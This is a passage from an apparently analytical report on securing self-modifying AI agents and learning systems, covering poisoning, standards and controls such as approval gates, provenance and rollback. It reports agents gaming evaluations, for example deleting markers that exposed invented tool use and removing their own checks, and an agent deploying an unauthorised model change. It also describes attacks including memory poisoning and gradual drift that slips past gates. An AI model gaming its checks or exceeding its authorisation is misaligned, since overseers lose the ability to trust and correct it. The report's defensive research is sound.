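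The set-up made this outcome unusually easy. The model could not have learned kelp in its original training, so fine-tuning was a sensible repair. Irregular had also placed the weights, training tools and deployment controls within the agent's reach, along with the values it was trying to recover. A company that kept those controls separate from its coding agents would not give them the same opportunity. The result applies most directly to organisations that run their own open-weights model, reuse it for several purposes and give a maintenance agent broad access. The agent's failure was making a lasting change to a shared component without separate authorisation, not gaming a score.

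Direct edits to the weights can also fail more obviously, by breaking the model. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that altered some of them without training. Its best edit raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Ordinary performance tests can detect a broken model, but not that a model has memorised a customer's address while improving at its task.

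### Does this belong to security?

One reason to treat these failures as reliability problems is that a threat model must specify an attacker and the attacker's goal. Feldt's simulator had no attacker, and nobody outside the project could reach it. Better tests and a corrected calculation solved the problem, as with other software faults. Counting every mistaken objective as a security problem would extend the term to many ordinary engineering errors.

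Security engineers also prepare for opponents who change their methods in response to a defence. Ordinary faults do not adapt in this way, but faults in a system with an update loop can. When Ofria changed his test, selection favoured organisms that could still get past the new version, so he faced a similar succession of workarounds even though he had no opponent.

The main reason to treat such failures as security problems is that an outsider could exploit them. In the refund simulation, one generous decision and one high rating changed the agent's later behaviour. A customer who wanted more refunds could poison the agent's memory through permitted actions alone, by requesting a refund and giving a high rating, which would leave the same kind of record.

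Faults that rarely occur by accident can also become frequent once an attacker is involved. Suppose an agent writes a tool that fails on one input in a million, and the service receives 10,000 inputs a day. The fault will appear by accident about once every 100 days, which a reliability engineer might accept, but an attacker who discovers the input can send it every minute. The archive tool is an example, because few people would accidentally create a path that escapes the intended folder, but an attacker can easily create one.

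Evolution can produce the same behavior as an attack without anyone intending it. In a 1997 student competition at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved program won by requesting moves extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. Lehman and colleagues present this as an example of surprising evolution. If a person had crashed the programs deliberately, it would have been a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable by exhausting its resources.

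Access is therefore a better basis for distinguishing reliability problems from security weaknesses. A flaw in a private simulator can remain a reliability problem as long as outsiders cannot influence the simulator's inputs or use its results. The same flaw becomes a security weakness when the evolved software goes into a product, or when customers' ratings enter the evaluator. Self-modification can expose a flaw to outsiders without changing the flaw. In Irregular's test, the repaired model served every user of the application, so all of them could obtain information from the training data as soon as the agent deployed the model.

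## Do existing security frameworks cover these attacks?

If outsiders' access turns a fault into a security weakness, access control looks like the obvious protection. The evidence on that has been mixed so far. Published fingerprints expose some doctored datasets and code scanners should catch some contaminated agents, but several attacks used nothing except input that anyone may send. The claim that conventional IT security leaves a gap here is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

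1. Conventional controls decide who may change a system and check that its stored files are unaltered.
2. In a learning system, input that people are permitted to send changes the system's behaviour.
3. An attack can therefore succeed while every access rule holds and every file carries a valid signature.

One genuine case is enough to make the conclusion true, so the argument would hold even if a company stopped most poisoning by ordinary means.

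### What conventional controls check

Three widely used frameworks are a fair test of the first premise. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Its 2022 edition has an annex of 93 controls, including access rights, secure login, protection against malware and change management. Each organisation chooses among them based on its own risk assessment. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes to aim for, such as managed identities and protected data, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates a product against a written set of security claims, and the certificate applies to the evaluated version.

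Taken literally, the premise is too strong. The first two frameworks also call for risk assessment, monitoring and recovery, so a company with a spam filter could list poisoning among its risks and act on it. But neither framework gives the company a method for judging how a permitted email will later affect the filter. More accurately, the conventional controls specific enough to block something rely on identity, permission and matches to known copies, while the duties broad enough to include poisoning leave the method to the organisation.

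Under Common Criteria, a vendor that changes a certified product must either show that the change does not affect the evaluation result or submit the product for evaluation again. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold no longer matches the evaluated version after its first change. For simpler learners, a vendor could argue that the learned state is only data, like the rules an administrator adds to a firewall. The certificate would then cover the update routine but not what it learns.

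Integrity checks run into the same problem. A conventional check computes a fingerprint $H$ of a stored file and compares it with a reference value:

$$H(\theta_t) = H_{\text{ref}}$$

In the averaging detector, the stored count rises with every accepted reading, so the fingerprint changes each time and there is no fixed reference value to check it against. The operator can leave the stored numbers out of the check, but then the check protects only the program. Alternatively, the update routine can sign each new state. The signature proves only that the proper routine produced the state, so a centre that an attacker has dragged five radii still gets a valid signature.

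The web-traffic detector that Kloft and Laskov attacked in simulation is a good test case because the poisoning data consisted of harmless-looking requests to a public server.

| Control | What it checks | Result during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whether the sender may contact the server | Pass, because anyone may |
| Encryption | Whether someone altered the request on its way | Pass |
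| Format check | Whether the request is well formed | Pass |
| Code signature | Whether the detector's program is the installed one | Pass |
| Signed state | Whether the update routine wrote the new centre | Pass |
| Limit per sender | Whether one address sends too much traffic | Slows the attack unless the attacker has many addresses |

An attacker with enough addresses gets through even though all six controls work as intended. This is enough to support the conclusion, although the evidence comes from a simulation on recorded traffic. The attacks on Gmail's filter suggest the same is true of a real service, but too little about them is public to check each control.

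### Input validation and supply-chain security

Some conventional security controls apply to these attacks. Validating input and vetting suppliers are already part of IT security, so one objection to the claim of a gap is that defending against poisoning only puts old tools to a new use. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. NIST also recommends conventional measures against targeted poisoning, including access controls on training data, validation, and records of where a dataset came from.

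The label matters less than what the controls measure. An ordinary validator looks at one input $x$ and asks whether it is safe to process. Whether $x$ is poison depends on the state it meets and on what the updated system will do later. If $L(\theta)$ is the harm that a system in state $\theta$ causes on future inputs, the quantity of interest is

$$L(f(\theta, x)) - L(\theta)$$

where $f(\theta, x)$ is the state after learning from $x$. The defence that Nelson and colleagues tested for SpamBayes was a check of this kind, and it missed the focused attacks. So validation can cover the effects of learning, but the defender has to estimate $L$ without knowing which inputs the attacker cares about. Format checks and malware scans do not face that problem.

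It also matters where a check is placed. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, the more exposed of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested. All 40 persisted along the path by which the agent changes itself, while the agent's own security scanner blocked one. The scanner was a conventional control, already installed, but it covered very little of the path that the attacks took. The 100% persistence rate is much higher than the 27% that Dash and colleagues found when a stored false fact also had to influence a later session, so the result depends heavily on the payload and on what counts as success.

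NIST says that one supply-chain check, scanning model files for vulnerabilities, can help with some risks, but that new approaches are needed to find a fault someone trained into a model. It suggests treating models as untrusted components and limiting what their output can do. For example, a bank might let a model draft a payment and have ordinary code check the recipient against a list.

In a 2026 case, an ordinary weakness gave malicious content lasting influence over a coding agent. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. A developer copied a repository and approved the agent's offer to install missing packages. Malicious content then reached the agent's permanent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically. It also influenced the system prompt and could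 keep affecting the agent in other projects and after a restart.

Vetting the package, a conventional control, might have stopped MemoryTrap at the start. But the developer was entitled to approve the installation, so no access rule failed. Anthropic fixed the problem by removing user memories from the system prompt, which gave stored text less authority but didn't restrict who could write it. A tool that OWASP offers against memory poisoning also uses a conventional control for only part of its protection. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, its fingerprints detect changes to fixed entries made outside the normal route. A false preference that the agent saves itself arrives by the normal route, so the tool relies on separate detectors to screen it.

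### Treating each update as a release

Software companies already have a procedure in which someone proposes a new version, others review and test it, and a responsible person approves the release. If every update to a learning system went through this procedure, the second premise would be much weaker, because permitted input could not change the system's behaviour until someone had looked at the result.

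Whether this is practical depends on how often the system changes. Suppose a review takes half an hour. A spam filter that retrains weekly needs 26 hours of review a year. An agent that updates its memory after each of 20 daily sessions needs 3,650 hours, the work of about two full-time reviewers. A detector that learns from one reading a second makes over 31 million changes a year, which nobody can review one by one.

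The operator can collect changes and release them in batches, but the system is then out of date between releases. If normal traffic drifts by $0.0005r$ per reading, a detector that releases a new centre every 1,000 readings is off by a further $0.5r$ at the end of each batch. This may be tolerable for a spam filter, but it removes the reason for learning in use if a monitor has to follow rapid changes in network traffic.

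Some of ETSI's requirements fit poorly with continuous updates for the same reason. Operators have to tell users before they update a model, which is simple for a yearly release but can mean just a standing notice for a model that changes every second. Developers have to tune models in a separate environment, but an online learner tunes itself on the live service. These rules suit software that passes through distinct stages, whereas an update loop combines them.

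Even with time for a review, the reviewer needs a standard to judge against. Suppose that a company accepts each new version if its score is at most 1% lower than the previous version's. Twenty versions in a row can pass and leave the score at

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

of its original value. The three-week attack on network monitoring that Rubinstein and colleagues studied worked in this way. ETSI recommends a new round of security testing after a *major* update, and an attacker who takes small enough steps may never cause one.

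Change management therefore suits systems with few, discrete updates that someone can hold back. Applying it to other systems means letting them change less often, which may be sound but gives up some of the learning the company wanted from them.

### What the newer AI frameworks cover

A third objection is that frameworks written for AI have since filled the gap. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has a list for chatbots and similar applications. Lin and colleagues criticise it because it catalogues risks at deployment without considering how self-modification changes them. In December 2025, OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers agents that plan and act and had contributions from more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). Its sixth entry is the corruption of memory and other stored context, which OWASP (2025) says alters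 behaviour long after the first contact.

Other entries on the OWASP list are close to the attacks covered so far. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the fourth entry as compromised tools, prompts, plugins or agents from suppliers, which would include a planted skill. In Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, the eighth entry is a single fault that spreads across agents and tools, and the tenth is a "rogue agent" that drifts or falls under someone's influence and then does harm beyond its intended scope. *OWASP ASI06*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, also describes memory poisoning as including slow drift from repeated small contaminations, which is the boiling-frog attack applied to an agent.

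NIST's taxonomy has the most detailed treatment of poisoning. Its account of real attacks highlights the risks of online learning, and it warns that backdoors in a downloaded model can persist through a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training. NIST also notes that most defences rest on experiments instead of proofs and may fail against new attacks. For one class of targeted poisoning, researchers have proved that no defence can work in general. In March 2025, NIST described security research on agents as still at an early stage. The taxonomy's VirusTotal case comes from MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI, so practitioners have also recorded poisoning of a system that kept learning.

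ETSI's standard turns such concerns into requirements, marked by "shall", and recommendations, marked by "should". European standards bodies adopted it in December 2025 and had until 30 September 2026 to publish it nationally and withdraw conflicting standards. Developers, operators and those who control the data *shall* repeat their checks on data when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Operators *should* be able to restore a known good state, and they and developers *should* monitor for both gradual and sudden changes in behaviour. ETSI also acknowledges that poisoned public data will probably be discovered only after training, if at all, and requires developers to record where they got public data.

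The newest of these documents is ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on threats to AI systems throughout their life cycle. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, gives the standard's publication date as 14 October 2026. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, with about a page of advice on each. An annex covers federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model.

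| Framework | Poisoning | Changes after deployment | Inheritance across versions | A checker that can itself be changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Yes, in detail | Yes: risks of online learning, and repeated evaluation after release | Partly: backdoors that survive further training | Warns that attackers can fool detectors |
| ETSI standard | Yes | Yes: repeated data checks, new tests after major updates, monitoring | Partly: records of data sources and a known good state | No provision |
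| OWASP agentic list | Yes, for memory, retrieved text and supplied components | Yes, for memory and context | Partly: across sessions and between agents | Nearest entry is rogue agents |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Yes | Its scope is the whole life cycle | Not among the threats that IsecT names | Not among the threats that IsecT names |

Fooling a checker differs from changing it, which matters when reading the last column. NIST warns that a language model that screens another model's output is open to attack and may fail on the same inputs, but in that case the checker itself is unchanged. The agent that removed the markers from its own log is a different case, because the detector worked correctly but the log could no longer show the fault. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* lists reward hacking, or gaming an assigned metric, among the patterns of rogue agents. The entry therefore covers the marker case,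 but it does not require anyone to put the metric beyond the agent's reach. ETSI defines guardrails as predefined constraints on what a system does, which assumes that they stay as the designer set them.

The frameworks also differ on whether they cover faults that no attacker caused. NIST's taxonomy excludes them, and IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for largely ignoring design errors and accidents. OWASP, however, counts agents that drift without outside influence as rogue agents. A company that used only NIST's taxonomy would therefore cover the poisoned benchmark but not the deleted markers, although both leave it with an agent whose high score means little.

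### Three attacks against ETSI's requirements

A framework can list an attack and still do little to prevent it. ETSI's standard is specific enough to test against three of the attacks described earlier, by asking which requirements a company would have to violate for each attack to succeed.

In one attack, coding agents learned from a poisoned benchmark to switch off certificate checks. ETSI requires a security risk assessment of any external component, and it requires developers to test the systems they release. If a company applied both rules to each evolved agent, a standard code scanner would probably find the disabled check. But a team might apply neither rule if it doesn't count the benchmark as a component because it is only a test, or the twelfth generation of an agent as a new release because it is the same product as the first.

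The standard covers gradual poisoning of a detector better. The requirement to repeat data checks under continuous learning applies directly, and ETSI suggests limiting the rate of access to stop attackers from rapidly poisoning a model. But how far an averaging detector eventually shifts depends on the attacker's *share* of the data, so a limit that slows everyone equally delays the attack without making the shift any smaller.

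| Attacker's readings per hour | Honest readings per hour | Attacker's share | Furthest shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 20% | $0.25r$ |
| 100 (all senders halved) | 400 | 20% | $0.25r$ |
| 42 (attacker alone limited) | 800 | 5% | $0.05r$ |

An operator who halves everyone's access could comply with the standard and gain nothing except time.

The ETSI standard fits agent-written skills least well. It defines data poisoning as the introduction of malicious data into training datasets, and it ties the repeated checks to revisions of the model. When a coding agent copies harmful code from a planted skill into a new one, no training takes place and the model stays the same, so on a narrow reading neither rule applies. Two other rules might apply. Companies have to keep an inventory of their assets and control versions of them, and developers should log changes to prompts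 and other configuration. A company that counts every skill its agent writes as an asset would at least know which skills exist, which it needs to know to remove the infected ones.

ETSI published the first version of these requirements in April 2025, so it may not have been thinking mainly of agents with growing skill libraries. Revising the definition of poisoning to include memory and skills would close part of this gap without any new technique.

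### The law on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act addresses learning after release more directly than most technical standards. Article 15 applies to *high-risk* systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. It requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a ranking program places graduates of one college near the bottom. They get no interviews, so when the program retrains on last month's interviews, the data appear to confirm the low ranking. The Act thus covers a failure that NIST's taxonomy excludes because it requires no attacker.

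The same article requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. Its wording is open to argument on two points. It refers to manipulation of the training data set, which may not include an agent's memory. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's behaviour. That phrase reflects an assumption that attackers lack authorisation, but someone who sends 500 invented job applications is permitted to apply for a job. A court might well decide that this permission does not extend to retraining the program.

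The Act also requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43 after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.

This exemption makes continual learning legally workable, but much depends on what the provider documents. Suppose the ranking program's documentation specifies monthly retraining and an accuracy of at least 90% on held-out applications. Poisoned applications then train the program to put any CV with a certain phrase at the top. If the phrase does not occur in the held-out set, accuracy stays at 90% and the update looks like one of the planned changes. The duty to guard against poisoning still applies, but the planned measurements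 would not reveal the attack. A plan that also limited where the data may come from, or how far rankings may move between versions, would give the provider more ways to notice it.

These duties are not yet in force for most of the systems concerned. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

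Medical devices in the United States have a similar arrangement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. The manufacturer can instead describe future changes in a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The agency's guidance for AI software, completed in December 2024, recommends that the plan include three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, if the plan for a tumour-detection program specifies retraining on images from new scanners and a minimum detection rate, the manufacturer can retrain the program as planned without another application.

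Under the FDA's plans, the rules for accepting a change lie outside the device being changed. The manufacturer can update the device under the protocol, but changing the protocol itself generally requires a new submission. The FDA's authorisation would therefore no longer cover a device that rewrote its own acceptance test. None of the technical frameworks in the table separates the rules from the system so clearly. However, the FDA designed this separation for safety and effectiveness, and a protocol that tests only the detection rate could pass a backdoored model, as in the European example. The plans also work only for changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, which excludes an agent that invents its own improvements.

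### Which part of the gap remains

NIST, ETSI, OWASP, ISO/IEC 27090 and the European law all now cover poisoning. The claim that security frameworks ignore it may have been fair when the only guidance was written for ordinary software, but it is out of date. Frameworks now also address changes after deployment, although ETSI's most useful provisions on gradual change are recommendations and the European duties do not yet apply.

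A weaker form of the section's opening argument still holds. A valid login and a valid signature don't show what permitted input will do to the next version, and the AI frameworks support this point by adding other kinds of checks. The frameworks also partly cover inheritance. They address backdoors that survive training and memory that persists between sessions, but a company has to interpret their wording broadly to cover a skill that an agent copied from another skill whose original is gone.

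The clearest omission is still the case where a system can change its own checker. Conventional security could help most here. File permissions would have stopped GenProg's candidate from deleting the answer files, and they could have kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent away from the code that wrote its markers. ETSI already requires that an AI system get only the permissions it needs on other systems, but it has no matching rule for the evaluator and update routine in the system's own loop.

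Such a rule would have prevented improvements to the logging code along with the cheating. The agent that reached 1.67 by legitimate means came from a lineage that had made those improvements. The designer has to decide which parts of the loop the system may improve and which must stay fixed, and none of the four technical frameworks covers how to make that decision.

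## Controls on updates: fixed checks, provenance and rollback

A designer who wants part of an update loop to stay fixed first has to know whether that is possible. If a system may rewrite any part of itself, can it contain a check that it cannot rewrite? Lin and colleagues argue that it cannot. Their argument from optimizer–optimizee collapse rests on three premises:

1. The system may change any component of its own architecture.
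2. Its safety checks are components of that architecture.
3. Selection favours changes that raise the score, and checks tend to lower it by taking time or rejecting high-scoring output.

The first two premises imply that the system can remove its checks, and the third implies that it will tend to do so even if nobody intends it.

One reply is that the second premise is false, because the system runs on a host computer that can keep files the agent's account has no permission to change. A separate machine can hold the signing keys and sign a new version only after it passes the tests. The evaluator can also run there and return only a score. Even if the agent rewrites its own copy of a check, the host still applies the original. Lin and colleagues recommend this themselves and compare it to hardware-enforced memory protection. Their argument is therefore sound for checks inside the loop, but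 it does not show that every update loop must lack a fixed check.

Some designs already restrict which parts of a system can change. In *ETA* (2026), a robot's language model may propose changes to the robot's skills but cannot rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules. A separate program tests each change before it takes effect. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) allows changes only to named blocks of prompt text.

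However, the loop cannot improve the fixed parts, even when they are wrong. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a checker that discards any optimisation without a valid certificate of correctness. When it rejects one, a repair agent may edit the optimisation, the checker or both, because the checker sometimes rejects a correct certificate. The agent is instructed to preserve the compiler's main correctness theorems, so the protection depends on whether something the agent cannot change verifies those theorems. A fixed part can also be the one most worth improving. In the Hyperagents experiments, most of the gain that carried over to a new kind of work came from the meta agent, which a cautious designer might have kept fixed.

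An outside check also fails if an attacker can influence the data it uses. The coding agents could not alter the poisoned benchmark, but it still worked as its author intended. Protecting an evaluator from changes ensures that every version takes the same test, but that test may reward the wrong thing.

### Changes that need a proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and what is known about the environment. It also contains a utility function that defines what counts as useful, and a searcher that looks for a new program and a proof of its benefit.

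This design has no permanently fixed check either. An overview of the history of AI, *2006* (2007), notes that the permitted rewrites include those that destroy the proof searcher. A change can replace the searcher only if it has passed the searcher's own test.

Current systems accept changes on much weaker evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the original Gödel machine's proof requirement with benchmark scores, which cover only the tasks tested rather than every situation the axioms describe. However, requiring a proof would not have prevented the case in which an agent deleted the markers that revealed its invented tool use. Deleting them did raise the score, so a valid proof could have existed if that score had been the utility function. A proof also offers no protection if an attacker has supplied false information about the environment.

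The larger obstacle is practical, because a proof would need axioms that describe how a language model will behave on unfamiliar code, and nobody has them. There is also a logical difficulty. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), approving a successor is harder than approving a single action, because the first agent has to vouch for every judgement the successor might make. The problem is easier if the successor may only think and not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

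Proofs are more practical for narrow changes. In *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026), an untrusted optimiser submits a rewritten program and names the type of change it has made. A separate checker compares the two versions and accepts the new one only if that type allows the differences. Designers don't have to anticipate every kind of misbehaviour, but they do have to define the permitted types beforehand, which is hard for a goal as broad as "become better at coding".

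### Comparing two compilers

Thompson's compiler attack has an answer that requires neither a fixed check nor a proof about the suspect program. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, uses a second compiler to test the first. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ an independent compiler, and write $C(s)$ for the program that a compiler $C$ produces from $s$. The procedure has four steps:

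1. Confirm that the suspect compiler reproduces itself, so that $A(s) = A$.
2. Compile the source with the independent compiler to get $X = T(s)$.
3. Use the result to compile the same source again, which gives $Y = X(s)$.
4. Compare $Y$ with $A$, bit by bit.

$X$ and $A$ usually contain different machine code, because two compilers translate the same source differently. If $A$ is clean, however, both carry out the instructions in $s$, so they produce the same output from the same input and $Y = A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's hidden code, $Y$ differs from $A$, because that code is missing from the source and is therefore absent from both $X$ and $Y$.

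The independent compiler can be inefficient, but it must translate $s$ correctly and not contain the same hidden code. A match shows that the suspect program corresponds to its source. The source could still be malicious, but reviewers can now check for that by reading it.

The procedure needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Agents usually do not meet this requirement because a language model's output is partly random. Two runs from the same parent and the same logs can produce different scaffolds without any contamination. Removing the randomness would not make two different models produce the same scaffold, because there is no definition of the one correct improvement to an agent, whereas a programming language's definition fixes what a program should do.

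A defender can instead compare the behaviour of agents from two lineages. Roesner and Kohno compared agents from poisoned and clean runs. In the three set-ups where the certificate attack succeeded and clean runs were available, only the agents from poisoned runs wrote vulnerable code. The researchers knew which fault to count, but a defender may not. A comparison can also miss the fault if both lineages were exposed to the same poisoned material. The same poisoned benchmark contaminated SICA with either of two language models, so comparing those two agents would not have revealed the fault.

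### Approval gates

An approval gate holds back a proposed change until it meets a condition. The simplest conditions are mechanical. In the system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), one language model proposes changes to a prompt, another audits them, and a program runs four fixed checks. The program limits how many examples can be added and how much the instructions can change. It also searches for text that tells the model to read files, browse or run commands, and confirms that the output format is unchanged. The program's rejection stands even if the auditor approves the change.

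Argument cannot change the result of such rules, whereas SICA's reviewers endorsed an insecure instruction because it helped the score. But the rules catch only the problems they describe, so a short instruction to switch off certificate checks could satisfy all four.

Other gates test the changed system. *Enmo Safety* (2026) keeps an update only if it reduces unsafe behaviour on held-out data without increasing refusals of harmless requests. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies non-inferiority tests to several protected abilities. These tests check whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The paper warns that they do not control every possible failure.

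A small test can let changes through by luck. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examined GEPA, a program that rewrites an agent's prompts and keeps a new version if it beats its parent on four tasks. If both versions have a 40% chance of solving each task and every attempt is independent, the new version wins 36% of comparisons by chance. In the experiment, GEPA kept 33 of 181 changes, or 18%. Scores on the validation tasks rose by up to 22 percentage points, but on fresh tasks the final versions solved 35% to 45%, compared with 40% for the original.

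None of the three final versions weakened the rules on handling credentials, but two turned a template for notes into an instruction to log in with the credentials stored there. Three runs are too few to give a reliable rate. The experiment does suggest that an attacker may not need to raise the score, because a harmful change that has no effect on it can also pass.

A gate can also require a person's consent. Lin and colleagues found that OpenClaw, which asks the user before saving a new skill, blocked all 40 of their attacks. They counted an attack as blocked once it was queued for the user's approval, so the result shows that the gate covered every route they tried, but not how many of the attacks a busy user would have approved.

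Even a good gate eventually fails against repeated attempts. If it stops 90% of malicious updates, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

One successful attack may be enough if its effects persist. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a day for 100 days against a gate that blocks 90% of attempts. If each success affects only the day on which it happens, the system is compromised for about 10 days on average. If the first success contaminates the system until the end of the period, the average is about 91 days.

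| Malicious updates stopped | Chance that at least one of ten gets through | Bad days in 100 without persistence | Bad days in 100 with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 10 | 91 |
| 99% | 9.6% | 1 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.1 | 5 |

If one check stops 90% of harmful updates, adding a second that also stops 90% raises the total to 99% only if the two fail independently. Two language models used as checks may well fail together if they read the same persuasive justification for an update.

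### Supervision during self-evolution

Roesner and Kohno suggest human supervision as a further defence and cite an experiment with "simulated human" supervision. The experiment, reported in *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used a language model, Qwen3-30B, as the supervisor, so it does not measure how well people would supervise.

The experiment covered two systems, AZR and R-Zero, in which a model sets itself tasks, solves them and trains on the results. The supervisor commented on the tasks, the model's plans and reasoning, its output and the test results. It pointed out problems without giving solutions, and a summary of its comments became part of the model's instructions for later steps. As a control, Shi and colleagues gave the same models a fixed set of written rules without a supervisor. These are the averages over the six models they tested:

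| Measure | Original model | Self-evolution alone | With fixed rules | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of harmful prompts | 18.0% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 14.9% |
| Resistance to reward hacking | 59.8% | 46.4% | 51.2% | 60.6% |
| Score on coding tests | 54.7% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 57.6% |

Self-evolution alone made the models more willing to please users at the users' expense, which the reward-hacking test measures. Supervision reversed this on average without reducing the gains in coding. Its effect ranged from no change in the smallest AZR model to a rise in resistance to reward hacking from 34.1% to 73.2% in the largest R-Zero model. In the smallest AZR model, self-evolution also raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 15.6% to 24.1%, and supervision lowered it only to 22.5%. The resistance scores are all consistent with a test of 41 cases, where each case would change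 the score by 2.4 percentage points.

Shi and colleagues found that supervising 30% to 40% of the steps gave nearly the full benefit in the two models they tested this on. That is encouraging for controlling gradual drift, because a later comment can correct a problem that an earlier step introduced. It does not carry over to deliberate attacks, because a reviewer who reads a random 40% of updates misses, on average, 60% of the malicious ones. The supervisor in the experiment also had no veto, and nobody tried to poison the training or mislead the supervisor.

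Two papers describe procedures in which real people review proposed changes. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report on an agent that runs a digital avatar, a developer accepts, edits or rejects each plan for changes. After the tests, a person decides whether to adopt the new version or restore the old one. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), eight experts judged four proposed revisions. Each expert saw the evidence and chose a direction before seeing the system's proposal, which makes it harder for a well-written proposal to sway the reviewer. Nobody had tampered with the changes in either procedure, so neither shows how often people catch malicious ones.

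Operators may have another reason to pay for supervision. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) notes that unguided systems often quickly stop improving or even get worse.

### Provenance and the search for descendants

Some malicious updates will get through, so the operator needs a way to find them later. Each update's provenance record should list the parent version, the data and logs that led to the change, the test results and who approved it. *Enmo Safety* saves a copy of every version and records each update in an append-only log. Such a log has to be outside the agent's reach for the same reason the evaluator does.

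The provenance record has to stay attached to content when the system summarizes it. In the earlier example, an agent stored a stranger's emailed request for invoices as a user preference. If the record still linked that preference to the email, a defender who discovered that the sender was malicious could find the preference and remove it.

*memorywire* (2026) tested recovery of this kind by planting 30 malicious entries in an agent's memory. It scored each method by

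$$\text{recovery} = \frac{2\,E\,U}{E + U} \times R$$

where $E$ is the share of malicious content removed, $U$ the share of useful content kept and $R$ the resistance to the malicious content's return. A method that removes 90%, keeps 80% and has $R = 0.9$ scores 0.76. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does deleting everything. Records of where each entry came from were the most effective aid to recovery. Detectors that looked only at the content scored 0.036, because a plausible false fact contains nothing suspicious. The developers of the memory system also built the test, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

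In a branching lineage, the number of suspects grows quickly. If each version has two children and the operator detects a contaminated version after five further generations, the descendants number

$$2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62$$

Suppose a compromised version has two children, and each descendant also has two. After five generations there are 62 descendants, and checking them at half an hour each takes 31 hours. If the archive contains 2,000 versions and nobody recorded their parents, the operator may have to check them all, which takes 1,000 hours. Late detection removes much of the advantage of recording parents, because after ten generations there would be 2,046 descendants to check.

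A lineage record also helps an operator find where a fault began. Suppose a faulty agent has 1,000 ancestors in a single line, and the fault has persisted since it first appeared. The operator can test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the origin, and repeat, finding the origin in about ten tests. The method needs a test that reliably reveals the fault, so it would fail for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

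A list of each version's parents is not enough when agents share a memory or a skill library, because a version can copy a contaminated skill from an unrelated agent. The record also has to link each skill to the material its author read. Quarantining agent-written skills leaves fewer versions to check for contamination, since fewer can have read those skills.

### Rolling back text, code and weights

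Rollback restores an earlier version. If the fault is an instruction in a prompt or a few lines of code, the defender can often remove just that part and keep later improvements. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey on robots, also finds changes easier to audit when they are made outside the model's weights.

Lin and colleagues describe changes to weights as irreversible because nobody can roll them back precisely. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a saved copy restores the old weights exactly. But it also discards everything the model has learned since. Training explains why the two are hard to separate. Each step adjusts the weights $\theta$ by an amount $g$ that depends on the new example and on the current weights:

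$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\, g(\theta_0, x_1), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\, g(\theta_1, x_2)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each step. If $x_1$ was poisoned, the defender could calculate the first adjustment and reverse it. The result would still differ from a clean model, because the second adjustment started from the contaminated weights $\theta_1$. Over millions of steps, the influence of one example spreads through all the later adjustments.

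Even the averaging detector has this problem. An operator who knows that one of its $n$ readings $x$ was malicious can subtract it exactly:

$$c_{\text{clean}} = \frac{n\,c - x}{n - 1}$$

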